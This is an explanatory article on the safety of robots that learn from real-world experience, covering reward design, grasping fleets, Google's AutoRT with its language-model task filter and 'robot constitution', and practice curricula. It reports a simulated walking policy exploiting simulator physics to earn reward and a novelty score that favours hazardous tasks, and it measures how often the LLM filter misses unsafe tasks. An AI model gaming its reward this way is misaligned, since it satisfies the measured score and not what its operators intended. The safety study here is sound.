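# Safety of Robots That Collect Their Own Data and Learn in the Real World

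## What on-robot learning is and why it is done outside simulation

On-robot learning means changing a robot's control software using experience from physical hardware, not only from simulation. Conventional factory robots repeat the movements an engineer programmed until an engineer changes them. By contrast, a learning robot attempts a task, a person or a program judges the result, and a training procedure adjusts the software before later attempts. The idea goes back at least to 1992, when Benbrahim and colleagues had a machine learn in real time to balance a ball on a beam. Because the robot practices among real objects and sometimes near people, a failed attempt can damage the robot, break property or injure someone.

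A wheeled robot with one arm might, for example, have to clear a kitchen counter. It should put the dishes in the sink, wipe up the crumbs with a cloth and leave the salt where it is.

### Policy, episode, reward and return

The robot's policy is the learned program that turns sensor readings into the robot's next movement. In the kitchen, the input is camera images and joint angles, and the output is a stream of small motions of the wheels, arm and gripper. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Fleets of robots now supply some of the training data for these models.

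An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting scene to success, failure or a stop. How an episode ends affects what a robot can learn from it. The monograph *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recommends separate labels for a stop by the policy, a stop by the safety system, a person's emergency stop and an equipment failure. It also recommends defining success before collecting any data, as a state of the objects that someone can check, such as every dish being in the sink and none being chipped.

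Reward is a number that the robot receives after each action. The return adds up these rewards over time and gives later ones less weight. In the usual notation, a policy $\pi$ has the expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that may happen when the robot follows $\pi$.

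Suppose the kitchen robot receives a reward of 1 at the step when the counter is clear and 0 at every other step, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Finishing at step 100 gives a return of about 0.37, and finishing at step 200 gives about 0.13, so the robot scores higher by finishing sooner. This reward does not account for broken glasses. A designer can add a penalty for them, but it has to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of speed. If a hasty run breaks a glass at step 50 and finishes at step 100, it still scores higher than a careful run of 200 steps unless the penalty exceeds roughly 0.38.

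### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In imitation learning, the robot copies a demonstrator. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of states and actions. A person operates the arm to clear a counter several hundred times, and a training procedure adjusts the policy until its movements match the person's in the same situations. No one has to write a reward. But the method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, and a skilled demonstrator rarely makes the mistakes that a half-trained policy makes. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far left and tips a cup over, the robot faces a scene that its data may not contain, and its next movement is close to a guess.

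In reinforcement learning, the robot tries movements, and training makes those that led to a high return more likely. The robot can outperform its teachers or learn without them, but it has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. The kitchen robot might grip a wine glass more loosely than anyone ever showed it, to find out whether that works. A cloned policy also breaks things by mistake, but exploration adds uncertain actions that the designers intended.

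Inverse reinforcement learning falls between imitation and trial and error. It tries to recover the reward that a demonstrator was pursuing, then trains the robot on that reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, an operator who always moves the glasses first may be protecting them, or may start with whatever is nearest.

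Working systems often combine these methods. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), for example, human experts train the first version of the policy, and the robots then imitate their own successful attempts.

### Four sources of real data

Real robot data comes from four places:

- Teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot's movements directly, on site or remotely. The recordings show the task done competently and include the exact commands. They also carry the operator's habits, and a delay or a poor camera angle in the control equipment leaves its mark on the movements.
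- Scripted routines, in which an engineer writes a fixed motion (reach, close, lift) and the robot repeats it on varied scenes. BridgeData V2, a public collection of household-style manipulation, holds 9,731 scripted recordings beside 50,365 teleoperated ones.
- A learned policy acting alone. It reaches states that demonstrators avoid, such as slips, jams and near-collisions, and it shows where the policy's competence ends. Left to repeat what it already does well, it piles up episodes that teach little.
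- Ordinary field use, meaning the logs of robots at work. These reflect what customers really ask for, and routine events dominate them.

Letting robots collect data on their own saves less labour than it seems to. *Physical AI* cites a 2025 study by Mirchandani and colleagues, who found that resetting objects, detecting success and keeping conditions stable still took substantial effort, and that in some tasks a few more human demonstrations helped more than many autonomous episodes.

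### Why simulation does not suffice

Simulation has large advantages. Simulators run faster than real time, handle thousands of robots at once, and restore a saved scene exactly. The kitchen robot could drop a simulated glass a thousand times without breaking a real one. Simulation alone is often enough for walking robots. According to *Physical AI*, legged robots now routinely walk with policies trained entirely in simulation.

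Handling objects is harder, mainly because of contact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) measures a policy's failure to transfer as the absolute difference between its expected return in the simulator and in the real world, and lists contact among the key causes for arms and hands. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and touching surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators replace most of this with point contacts and simplified friction to run fast. In a tight insertion task, a soft contact model can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam.

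Soft objects, such as the kitchen robot's cloth, are even harder to simulate. *SimWeaver* (2026) compares its simulator for deformable objects with existing engines on cloth handling. In Isaac Sim, the cloth became unstable and the robot failed to grasp the garment. In Newton, cloth passed through rigid parts. The paper reports neither fault in its own simulator under identical motions. The comparison comes from SimWeaver's developers, but it suggests that better engineering can narrow this gap.

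The best measurements of the loss come from *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than a hundred training runs on real robots at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind. The tasks were lifting a cube with an arm, following steering commands with a four-legged robot and parking a model race car. All three policies solved their tasks in simulation but did worse on hardware. The arm reached the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it, mostly because the simulator left out details of the contact between gripper and cube. The car overshot its parking place. About ten minutes of practice on the real arm, including resets, brought its success rate close to perfect, though lifting one cube from a table is a far simpler task than handling objects on a kitchen counter.

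A policy trained in simulation can also learn behaviour that works only there. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot they built to resemble a popular simulated benchmark, along with a simulation of the robot itself. The reward was how far the ant moved in the desired direction during each step. In early experiments, the policy earned high rewards by rapidly switching motor commands between extremes, which made the ant's feet jitter. This moved the simulated ant forward, but the team could not reproduce the motion on the real one. The error was in the simulated physics rather than the reward. To correct it, the team sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors, checked whether the ant slid along the ground, and adjusted the softness and damping of the contact model until it did not.

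Lupu and colleagues mention this as an early trial and give no figures, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often. Their later experiment revealed a subtler, more troubling problem. After repairing the simulator, they trained 2,304 policies in it and tried ten of them, spread across the range of simulated speeds, on the real ant. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that was fastest in simulation ranked only sixth on hardware. A developer who trusted the simulator's ranking would have chosen the wrong policy.

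There is still a good case for simulation. Developers can correct flaws they find in a simulator, and they can randomly vary friction, mass and lighting during training so that a policy cannot rely on any single error. *Physical AI* reports that a vision-language-action model pretrained only on 630,000 simulated recordings matched a well-known model of the same design whose training had relied largely on real robots. According to the paper, such results are strongest when the outcome depends on geometry, as in picking up a rigid object. Tasks that depend on contact require calibrating the simulator against real measurements, so developers still need the hardware.

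Individual robots also differ, so a simulator that modelled a robot's design perfectly would still miss the particular properties of each machine. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays video games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. They let policies learn for six hours on one robot, then ran them on a second they had built to the same design. Scores fell in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept missing it by a small margin. When learning continued on the second robot in two of the games, performance partly recovered.

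Few researchers conclude that a robot should learn everything on hardware. As and colleagues consider learning from scratch on the real system likely to be highly unsafe and slow, so they train in simulation first and continue on the robot. The switch to hardware has its own hazard, which they call a downward spiral, in which the robot can get worse as it learns. Their method continually estimates the return each action will bring. The estimates from simulation are wrong under real physics, so some actions look better than they are. Training reinforces those actions, the robot moves into states it knows even less about, and the estimates get worse still. None of the three robots improved when the method updated the policy as often as the estimates. Updating the policy twenty times less often, in smaller steps, fixed the problem.

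### What changes on hardware

A physical robot cannot practise faster than real time, so the only way to gather experience faster is to add robots. Each of the 2,304 simulated ant policies had the equivalent of about 13 hours of practice, and one real ant robot would need more than three years of continuous walking to match their total. Javed and colleagues spent around 145 hours on repeated runs of six games. The world also keeps moving while a robot computes, so a glass rolling towards the edge of a counter will keep rolling before the robot can respond. The game-playing robot needed roughly 165 milliseconds to get from image to joystick movement, not counting any time for a neural network to choose an action.

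Scenes do not reset themselves either. In As and colleagues' experiments, a person returned the robot to a starting state after every episode. Lupu and colleagues avoided this by flipping the rewarded direction whenever the ant robot left a small circle, so that it would walk back. Its power and data cables still occasionally tangled in its legs, and an experimenter had to stop the run and free it. A kitchen has many more irreversible states, such as spilled milk or a broken plate, from which the robot cannot recover without human help.

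Mistakes in the real world can cause damage, starting with the robot itself. The ant wore holes in its feet and broke a leg during one run, and its walking scraped dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction. Lupu and colleagues cut the opening phase of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot. Javed and colleagues replaced worn plastic gears with metal ones, then found that the robot's jerky movements were wearing out the joystick. They softened the motion and added a reflex that cuts a motor's torque for a millisecond when its current passes a threshold. These are table-top machines, but an arm strong enough to lift a full pan can break a window or a person's wrist. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving a policy from an inaccurate simulator to a real robot can endanger the robot, its surroundings and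 anyone nearby.

### The learning loop

Robots that gather their own data go through a cycle of six steps, and each raises its own safety problem. For the kitchen robot it runs as follows:

1. Propose a task. A person, a schedule or another model picks "put the mugs in the sink". A bad choice here sends the arm towards a kettle that has just boiled.
2. Attempt it. The policy moves the robot, perhaps with some exploration, inside whatever limits on speed, force and space the engineers have set, while someone may stand ready to take over.
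3. Judge it. A person or a learned model decides whether the attempt succeeded. A judge that checks only for an empty counter will pass a robot that pushed the mugs onto the floor.
4. Reset. Somebody, or the robot, puts the mugs back. Until that happens no further practice on the same task is possible.
5. Update. Training changes the policy using the new episodes, and an error in the judging now becomes part of the robot's behaviour.
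6. Redeploy. The new policy goes back to the robot, or to every robot that shares it, and the cycle starts again.

As of late 2026, published on-robot learning systems range from single robots in university and company laboratories to the 96 robots of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, where people still label each outcome and reset the scene. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence presented a vision-language-action model that learns from experience. *HELP* (2026), a method for improving policies across many robots with less human labour, assigns different staff to watch several robots, reset scenes and take over remotely.

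## Robot fleets that gather their own data, from grasping arms to office robots

The first robots to gather their own data in bulk were arms that picked up objects and dropped them. Between 2015 and 2018, three projects collected more than 1.4 million grasp attempts, and people did little beyond putting out objects and switching the robots on. Later projects moved robots into homes and offices, where they needed new safeguards and usually more human work.

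### One attempt at a grasping station

A grasping station usually has an arm on a fixed mount, a two-fingered gripper, a bin of household objects and an over-the-shoulder camera. Levine, Pastor and colleagues built such stations at Google, and *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016) describes them in enough detail to follow a single grasp attempt.

The camera first photographs the bin without the gripper in view. The arm then moves in short steps. At each step, the software draws 64 possible movements at random, and a neural network estimates how likely each one is to end in a successful grasp if the gripper then closes. The software keeps the six best candidates and draws 64 new ones that resemble them. After three rounds, it sends the arm the best movement. The software chooses a new movement two to five times a second, so the arm can follow an object that rolls away.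 The fingers close once the estimated chance of success from closing on the spot is at least 90% of the estimate for the best further movement.

Next, the station checks whether the arm grasped anything. If the fingers stay more than a centimetre apart, they are probably holding something. This test can miss thin objects, so the station also photographs the bin before and after the arm drops whatever it has. If the two pictures differ, the arm was holding an object. The drop also returns the object to the bin, so the next attempt can begin straight away.

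One attempt gives the network several examples to learn from. If the attempt has $T$ steps, the station stores

$$(I_t,\; p_T - p_t,\; \ell) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T$$

where $I_t$ is the image at step $t$, $p_t$ is the position and angle of the gripper at that step, and $\ell$ is 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one. Each example pairs what the camera saw with the movement that remained and with the outcome. No person labels anything.

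### The grasping arms, 2015 to 2018

Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, ran both arms of a single Baxter research robot for eight to ten hours a day. People switched the robot on and placed objects on the table. Over 700 hours, it made about 50,000 grasp attempts on 150 objects. In most attempts, the robot picked a random point and gripper angle, lifted 20 centimetres and used a force sensor to check whether it had caught anything. A network trained on the results was 79.5% accurate at predicting whether a grasp on an unfamiliar object would work, compared with about 60% for a rule of thumb based on the object's width.

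Levine and colleagues scaled this up to between 6 and 14 arms at a time. In two months, the arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts, half of them random and half guided by the latest network, which the team updated four times. In a test of 100 grasps on new objects, the final system failed 20% of the time, while a hand-engineered system with a depth camera failed 35% of the time. Training on more data greatly reduced failures in a harder test, where the arm had to empty a bin. A network trained on the first eighth of the data failed on 47.5% of grasps, and one trained on all of it failed on 17.5%.

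Levine and colleagues write that people only replaced the objects and turned the system on during data collection, but this doesn't include maintenance. They thank three people for maintaining the robots, and photographs from the end of the project show grippers that had worn into visibly different shapes.

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the one-step prediction with reinforcement learning, so that the policy could make moves that only help later. Seven arms collected 580,000 grasps over four months. They ran for about 800 hours in total, or roughly 114 hours each, so they were idle for most of that time. Staff swapped the objects every four hours during business hours and left the arms unattended at night and on weekends. After a last round of 28,000 grasps with the newest version of the policy, the final policy succeeded in 96% of attempts to pick up objects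 it had never seen, compared with 87% without that round.

The QT-Opt policy also learned tricks that nobody had programmed. It broke apart a block puzzle that was too wide for the gripper, and it knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. These moves are harmless in a bin of test objects, but a kitchen robot that learned to knock over bottles would spill an open one.

### Why the arms needed so little supervision

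The arms could run unattended because their stations limited the harm from almost every mistake. An arm on a fixed mount cannot drive into a person or a shelf, and software limits kept it within its own workspace. Kalashnikov and colleagues found that these limits sometimes kept the gripper from reaching small objects that had rolled into corners.

Levine and colleagues kept the objects within reach by using a bin, with sloped sides so that nothing could wedge into a corner. Pinto and Gupta used an open table, and the objects their robot dropped sometimes bounced or rolled off. They kept the table cluttered so there was always something left to grasp.

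The objects were sturdy and mostly small, such as staplers, sponges and tape dispensers. A bad grasp left them in the bin, so the arms rarely reached an irreversible state. The task also reset itself, because dropping an object set up the next attempt.

Wrong labels did little harm either. Kalashnikov and colleagues looked at 28 grasps that their camera check had marked as failures and found that three had succeeded, probably with objects too small to change the picture much. The policy still reached a 96% grasp success rate.

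The same conditions limited what the robots could learn. Levine and colleagues warned that their policy was unlikely to work on shelves or in narrow cubbies, because every training grasp was on a flat surface.

### Into homes, onto plates and through office buildings

*Robot Learning in Homes* (Gupta, Murali and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed arm and bin with several mobile robots that cost less than $3,000 each to build. They collected about 28,000 grasps in six homes. The team used small, weak robots instead of a protected station. The arm could lift only 0.3 kilograms, and the base had to stay within an area two metres wide so that it would not hit furniture. The robots moved about at random and tried to grasp objects the team had scattered around. The base's battery lasted an hour and a half, so someone presumably had to recharge the robots often.

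The team then tested the policy in three other homes, found through Airbnb, where it succeeded in 62% of grasps. A policy trained on Pinto and Gupta's Baxter data succeeded in 18%. Some of that gap may come from the change of robot, because the cheap arms were much less accurate than a Baxter. Data from the cheap arms alone allows a cleaner comparison. A network trained in a single lab setting correctly predicted the outcome of 56% of home grasps, and the same network trained on data from homes correctly predicted 73%. This smaller difference also suggests that robots that practise in one place learn some things that are true only there.

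Three years later, a Google team kept the arms and bins but no longer relied on a task that resets itself. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) had seven robots learn twelve tasks at once, including lifting a particular plastic food item and placing it in one section of a divided plate. Because an object on a plate does not return to the bin by itself, the team chained tasks together, so that a successful lift set up an attempt at placing, and used a mechanism to reset the bins.

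The old drop test could not detect whether a carrot was in the correct section of the plate, so the team trained a success detector on the final image of each episode. The robots no longer needed much tending, but people had to label about 5,000 images per task by hand. The final policy lifted an object of any kind in 89% of attempts, but its success rate averaged only 58% over all twelve tasks and was 29% on the hardest.

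Google's waste-sorting fleet operated with almost none of the protective conditions. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes wheeled, one-armed robots that moved misplaced rubbish between the recycling, compost and landfill trays of office buildings. A total of 23 robots served 30 waste stations in three buildings. Office workers with no part in the project filled the bins, and the robots encountered glass bottles, spilled liquids and overflowing trays.

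Software limits replaced the bin walls. The arm could move only to positions inside a box around the trays, and the base could move only within a rectangle in front of the station. The robot also built a three-dimensional map of its surroundings and cut a movement short if any part except its fingers would hit something. If the force at the wrist passed 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object, all motion stopped.

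Office waste stations do not reset themselves, because sorted rubbish stays sorted until someone throws more away. The team therefore collected most of its data in what it called robot classrooms, where 20 robots stood at 20 waste stations. People placed objects in the trays and shuffled them several times a day. The classrooms produced 540,000 episodes in four months, while the office buildings produced 32,500 in 14 months, less than 6% of the combined total. People also labelled the episodes as sorted or not, and rebuilt the most common office scenes in the classrooms so that the robots could practise them.

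In staged tests, the final policy sorted 84% of misplaced objects. It did worse in offices, where ordinary people supplied the waste. Herzog and colleagues found that the robots there reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two deployments during the pandemic, when the buildings were quiet, and by 39% in a third, after more people had returned. The 39% figure is the most reliable because it comes from 277 visits to a station, compared with 15 and 51 for the first two.

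### From autonomous attempts to teleoperation

The three early grasping collections consisted entirely of autonomous attempts, whether random, scripted or learned. Scripted episodes make up only about 16% of BridgeData V2, and the largest collections of 2025 and 2026 for vision-language-action models rely mainly on people. AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, runs data-collection centres where operators teleoperate the robots in most episodes, and other companies do the same. There, an operator drives a robot through an assigned task, someone restores the scene, and the operator starts again.

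Counting attempts makes the early collections look larger than they were. QT-Opt's 580,000 grasps averaged about five seconds each, while a teleoperated episode of clearing a table can take minutes. Even so, the autonomous share of the data has fallen from all of it to a minority.

One reason is that robots starting without demonstrations fail most of the time:

| Collection | How the robots chose their first attempts | Success rate of those attempts |
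|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | Random point and angle | 8% |
| Levine and colleagues | Random movements | 10–30% |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues, QT-Opt | Randomised script | 15–30% |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues, MT-Opt | Crude scripts, one for picking and one for placing | About 10% for picking, 47% for placing |
| Herzog and colleagues | Script with an object detector | About 20% |

These success rates are good enough for a grasp that takes seconds, but they fall quickly when a task has several steps. If MT-Opt's two scripts ran one after the other, and their successes were independent, about one attempt in 21 would pick up an object and place it. Doing this twice in a row would work about once in 450 attempts. A kitchen robot that had to put six mugs in the sink would almost never succeed, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Imitation learning needs successful attempts,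 and a trained operator succeeds most of the time.

Autonomous attempts also tend to resemble one another. Kalashnikov and colleagues showed this in a simulated version of QT-Opt. They compared data from the script, which nearly always moved the gripper down and then up, with data from a half-trained policy. Each source succeeded about 30% of the time. Training on 300,000 steps from the script produced a policy that succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 37% for 300,000 steps from the half-trained policy and 86% for an equal mix of the same total size. The scenes also lack variety, because the objects change only when a person changes them.

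Autonomous data can still be useful, especially for reinforcement learning, which can also learn from failures. In MT-Opt, a policy trained to lift a toy sausage from 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures succeeded 3% of the time. The policy for all twelve tasks used the same successes, plus many more failures from other tasks, and reached 39%. Some of that gain probably came from learning the other tasks too. Autonomous practice can also be fast. Seven robots made 11,000 attempts at lifting a cloth and 3,000 at covering an object with it in less than a day, which brought success rates to 70% and 44%.

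In the approach that has lasted, people provide the first successes and the robots add to them. *RoboCat* (2023), from Google DeepMind, starts with demonstrations of a new task instead of a script. A version of the model learns from them, practises the task on its own, and adds its attempts to the training data for the next general model. In all four tasks where the team compared the two approaches, this worked better than training the general model on the demonstrations alone. It is also safer than random exploration, because the robot has learned something about the task before it first moves by itself. Google's later AutoRT project used language models to choose the tasks.

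The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* follow a similar order in 2026, but unlike the seven QT-Opt arms, they still need people between attempts.

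## Language models that choose what robots practise

The early grasping arms had a single task, so nobody had to decide what they should try next. A robot that drives through offices and kitchens could attempt thousands of tasks, some of them dangerous. In January 2024, Google DeepMind presented AutoRT, a system in which a language model (a neural network that generates text) picks the tasks for a fleet of robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in enough detail to follow one episode from start to finish.

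### One AutoRT episode

Each robot has a wheeled base, one arm and a camera on its head. An episode has six steps:

1. Drive to a scene. The robots share a map of the building that records where objects are. Software compares the mapped objects with a fixed list of 71 names from earlier projects, such as "apple", "sponge" and "drawer", and picks a destination at random, with close matches more likely. The list is there to favour easy tasks, although it also contains "human" and "socket".
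2. Describe the scene. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes a description of the camera image and names five objects in it.
3. Propose tasks. By this point, the software has chosen who or what will control the arm: a simple grasping script, a person teleoperating, or Google's vision-language-action model RT-2. The language model receives the description, a set of written rules and a request that suits the controller. For the script, it proposes three objects to pick up. For RT-2, it proposes ten tasks of a few simple types, such as closing a drawer. For teleoperation, the request rules out "boring pick and place" and asks for ten complex, creative and dexterous tasks.
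4. Filter the proposals. A second prompt asks a language model to assign each task to one of the three controllers or reject it with a reason. The prompt includes worked examples, which reject "peel the banana" because the robot has one arm and "pick person" because a robot must not harm people. The software then draws one task at random from those that match the chosen controller.
5. Attempt the task.
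6. Score the episode for novelty. Software converts the first and last images into a list of numbers and measures how far this lies from the nearest of 1,000 clusters of earlier episodes. A larger distance means a more unusual episode. The robot then starts again, often at a new scene.

Ahn and colleagues call the written rules a robot constitution. Some adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The team dropped Asimov's clause about allowing harm through inaction, and ranked the robot's self-protection above obedience because people might ask for tasks that endanger it. Other rules exclude tasks that involve living things, sharp or electrical objects, or anything heavier than a book, and tasks that need two arms. Staff can add an instruction, such as "collect gardening tasks", in a final rule. The rules are all text in a prompt, so they can keep a task from starting but don't affect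 how the arm moves afterwards.

### What the robots collected

AutoRT ran for seven months in four office buildings, with just over 20 robots at its busiest. Ahn and colleagues count 53 different robots in all, while Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) gives 52. The robots collected about 77,000 episodes with more than 6,650 distinct instructions.

| Controller | Episodes | Success rate |
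|---|---|---|
| Grasping script | 73,293 | 21% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

The script ran 95% of the episodes, so the language model usually decided only which object the robot would try to pick up. The success rates imply about 18,000 successful episodes, roughly 2,500 of them by teleoperation. RT-2 did badly because the rooms and objects were unlike those in its training data, so the team ran it less often.

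A robot policy did only slightly better after training on the data. The team took RT-1, an older model that is cheaper to train than RT-2, and continued its training on an equal mix of its original data and AutoRT's. Its success at picking objects up from different heights rose from 0 of 24 attempts to 3 of 24, and its success at wiping rose from 1 of 10 to 3 of 10. These gains could be luck. Even if the new data had made no difference to picking, there would be about a 12% chance that all three successes came from the retrained model. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that such varied data is hard to learn from. The robots made only about 12 attempts per instruction on average.

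### Supervisors and guardrails

One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight robots that stayed in one place and were easier to watch. Staffing also determined the share of teleoperation. With one person for three robots, the software chose teleoperation for fewer than a third of episodes. The team prioritised keeping that person busy teleoperating, even if the other robots had to wait longer for help. Someone teleoperating one arm can't watch several others closely, so these ratios partly depend on how rarely the other robots do something that needs a quick response.

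Ahn and colleagues list guardrails that do not depend on the language model. Every robot had a physical emergency stop and paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold. The software gave each robot a boundary to stay within. Unless a barrier surrounded the workspace, at least one person had to keep all the robots in sight. Staff removed objects that a robot could not handle safely, and teleoperators checked each proposed task before performing it.

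Staff also scattered toys, soda cans and other objects from a collection of more than 100, and swapped them every day to give the language model more objects to choose tasks for. The robots therefore practised in real offices that people had partly prepared.

Google DeepMind says that AutoRT operated safely but that prompting and self-critique cannot guarantee safety on their own. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives the number of force stops, collisions or near misses, so readers cannot tell from them how often the robots needed the guardrails.

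### How much the filter caught

A language model is better at proposing feasible tasks than a template that joins a random verb to a visible object. Ahn and colleagues placed a robot in front of five scenes and generated 75 tasks with each method. The template's tasks were feasible 52% of the time and sometimes nonsensical, such as "open keyboard", while the language model's were feasible 83% of the time. But sensible proposals can still break the rules. When staff asked how to clean up a mess, the model once suggested unplugging a cable from the electronics on a desk.

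To test the filter, the team collected 259 proposals from 64 scenes and labelled each one by hand. They judged 31 unsuitable, meaning unsafe or impossible for the robot. The filter rejected 17 of these, along with 28 suitable proposals. It accepted the other 214, of which 14 were unsuitable.

| | Filter accepted | Filter rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable | 14 | 17 | 31 |
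| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

Filtering cut the share of unsuitable tasks from 12% to 6.5%. Ahn and colleagues would rather reject too many tasks than too few, but the filter missed 45% of the unsuitable tasks, and most of the tasks it rejected were suitable. With only 31 unsuitable tasks in the sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 71%.

All 14 unsuitable tasks that the filter missed in this sample were for teleoperation, and the teleoperators refused to perform them. This is good evidence for having a person check tasks after the filter, but weaker evidence that the filter works for robots acting alone, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 259 proposals were for the script or RT-2.

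The filter also has little information about the scene, since the prompt printed in the paper contains the rules, some examples and the list of tasks, but no image or scene description. "Pick up the cup" reads the same whether the cup is empty or full of hot coffee. The step that proposes tasks does receive a description, but Ahn and colleagues warn that it can contain invented objects or errors caused by motion blur. If the description leaves out a knife behind a cereal box, the model can't apply the rule against sharp objects to it.

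### Deliberately hazardous scenes

The team then set up five scenes with things the robot should not touch, including sharp items, lifelike toy animals and people. They tried three prompts for proposing tasks. One invited dangerous suggestions by telling the model its job was to disassemble an office, one left out the rules, and one included them. They also compared no filter, a filter without the rules and a filter with them. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were safe and feasible.

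| Filter | Prompt inviting danger | Prompt without rules | Prompt with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 49 (27%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Without rules | 11 of 43 (26%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| With rules | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Asking a model to filter the proposed tasks barely helped unless the prompt included rules about what to check for. With rules at both steps, 25 of the 30 accepted tasks were safe.

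The five bad proposals that the filter missed had passed the same rules twice. The filter with rules caught 34 of 36 bad proposals from the prompt that invited danger, but only 10 of 15 from the prompt that already included the rules. (The paper prints this last figure as 26 of 39, also 67%, but its other counts imply 10 of 15.) One likely reason is that the rules in the prompt had already removed the obvious cases, and a second check with the same rules tends to miss the same things. In a scene with a fire extinguisher, for example, the filter rejected a proposal to lift it because it was too heavy, but accepted one to rotate it to read the label. None of the rules mentions pressurised containers or fragile objects, although the paper says that the safety rules discourage handling fragile objects.

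Thirty tasks are enough to show that the rules help, since the gap between 18% and 83% is far too large to be chance, but too few to show how safe the system is. The true rate of safe tasks could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 66% to 93%, and the real uncertainty is wider because all 30 tasks came from the same five scenes. The scenes were also deliberately bad, so the figure does not estimate the risk in an ordinary office. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted task in 1,000 is unsafe would take about 3,000 accepted tasks in a row with none unsafe.

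### Why variety pulls against safety

Ahn and colleagues attribute the 14 misses to having asked for highly diverse teleoperation tasks. The most ordinary office tasks, such as picking up a sponge, are among the safest. A prompt that rules them out pushes the model towards tasks nobody has tried with this robot, and the people who write the rules can only cover hazards they have thought of.

The novelty score can also favour dangerous tasks, because it contains no term for danger. In a pilot study, the robot spoke its score aloud after each episode, and the supervisor rearranged the scene to raise the next score. The supervisor's scenes included crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects piled on chairs. This was harmless with a supervisor in charge, but a kitchen robot that used the same score to choose its own tasks would score higher for stacking wine glasses than for putting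 another mug in the sink.

Tasks still need variety, because robots learn little from repeating a few movements. As a compromise, AutoRT asked for creative tasks only when a person would perform them, and gave simple tasks to the script and RT-2. This let a person refuse the riskiest proposals, but the autonomous robots, which did nearly all the collecting, produced less varied data than the people did.

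### Tasks neither too easy nor too hard

AutoRT's score measures how unusual an episode is, not whether the robot is ready to learn from it. A self-generated curriculum uses the learner's own past performance to decide what it practises next. The idea is older than large language models. In *CLIC* (2019), for instance, a simulated agent ignores objects that are too easy or too hard to control and chooses those on which its ability is changing fastest. The agent also goes back to skills that it is losing, because a decline counts as much as an improvement.

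Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, apply the idea to tasks that a language model proposes. Their system gives each proposed task $\tau$ the score

$$\text{score}(\tau) = N(\tau) \cdot 4\,\bar r\,(1 - \bar r)$$

where $N(\tau)$ measures novelty and $\bar r$ is a cautious estimate of the success rate of the skills that the task needs. For each pairing of an object and a skill, novelty is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier attempts, and $N(\tau)$ is the average over the task's pairings. A new pairing therefore counts 1, and one with 99 earlier attempts counts 0.1. The other factor is 1 when the robot succeeds half the time and falls to 0.36 when it succeeds either 10% or 90% of the time. The practice took place in simulation, and the team's tests on a real robot were preliminary.

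On hardware, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, use a simpler rule. Their system, FIND, tracks the last 20 results for each task. A vision-language model looks at the table and identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene, and the software then draws one at random with weight

$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\; 1 - \hat p_i)$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the recent success rate on task $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum that keeps mastered tasks in rotation. If three tasks are possible and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their chances of selection are 7%, 36% and 57%. Zhang and Ge's formula would favour the 50% task if all three were equally novel.

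FIND gives the most practice to whichever task the robot does worst. This makes sense only if the robot can already do each task some of the time, which Fang and colleagues state as an assumption. *Deliberate Practice* (2026), which studies how to use a limited amount of practice, notes that always choosing the weakest skill can waste time on skills that are irrelevant or too hard to learn in the time available. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2024) avoids this by estimating how good the robot is at each skill, predicting how much one more round of practice would help, and calculating how much that would improve its success on the tasks people give it. A kitchen robot might then practise opening drawers, which many of its jobs require, before a harder skill that it rarely needs.

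FIND raised the average success rate over eight tasks from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people. In one representative six-hour run, the robot completed 456 episodes, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes.

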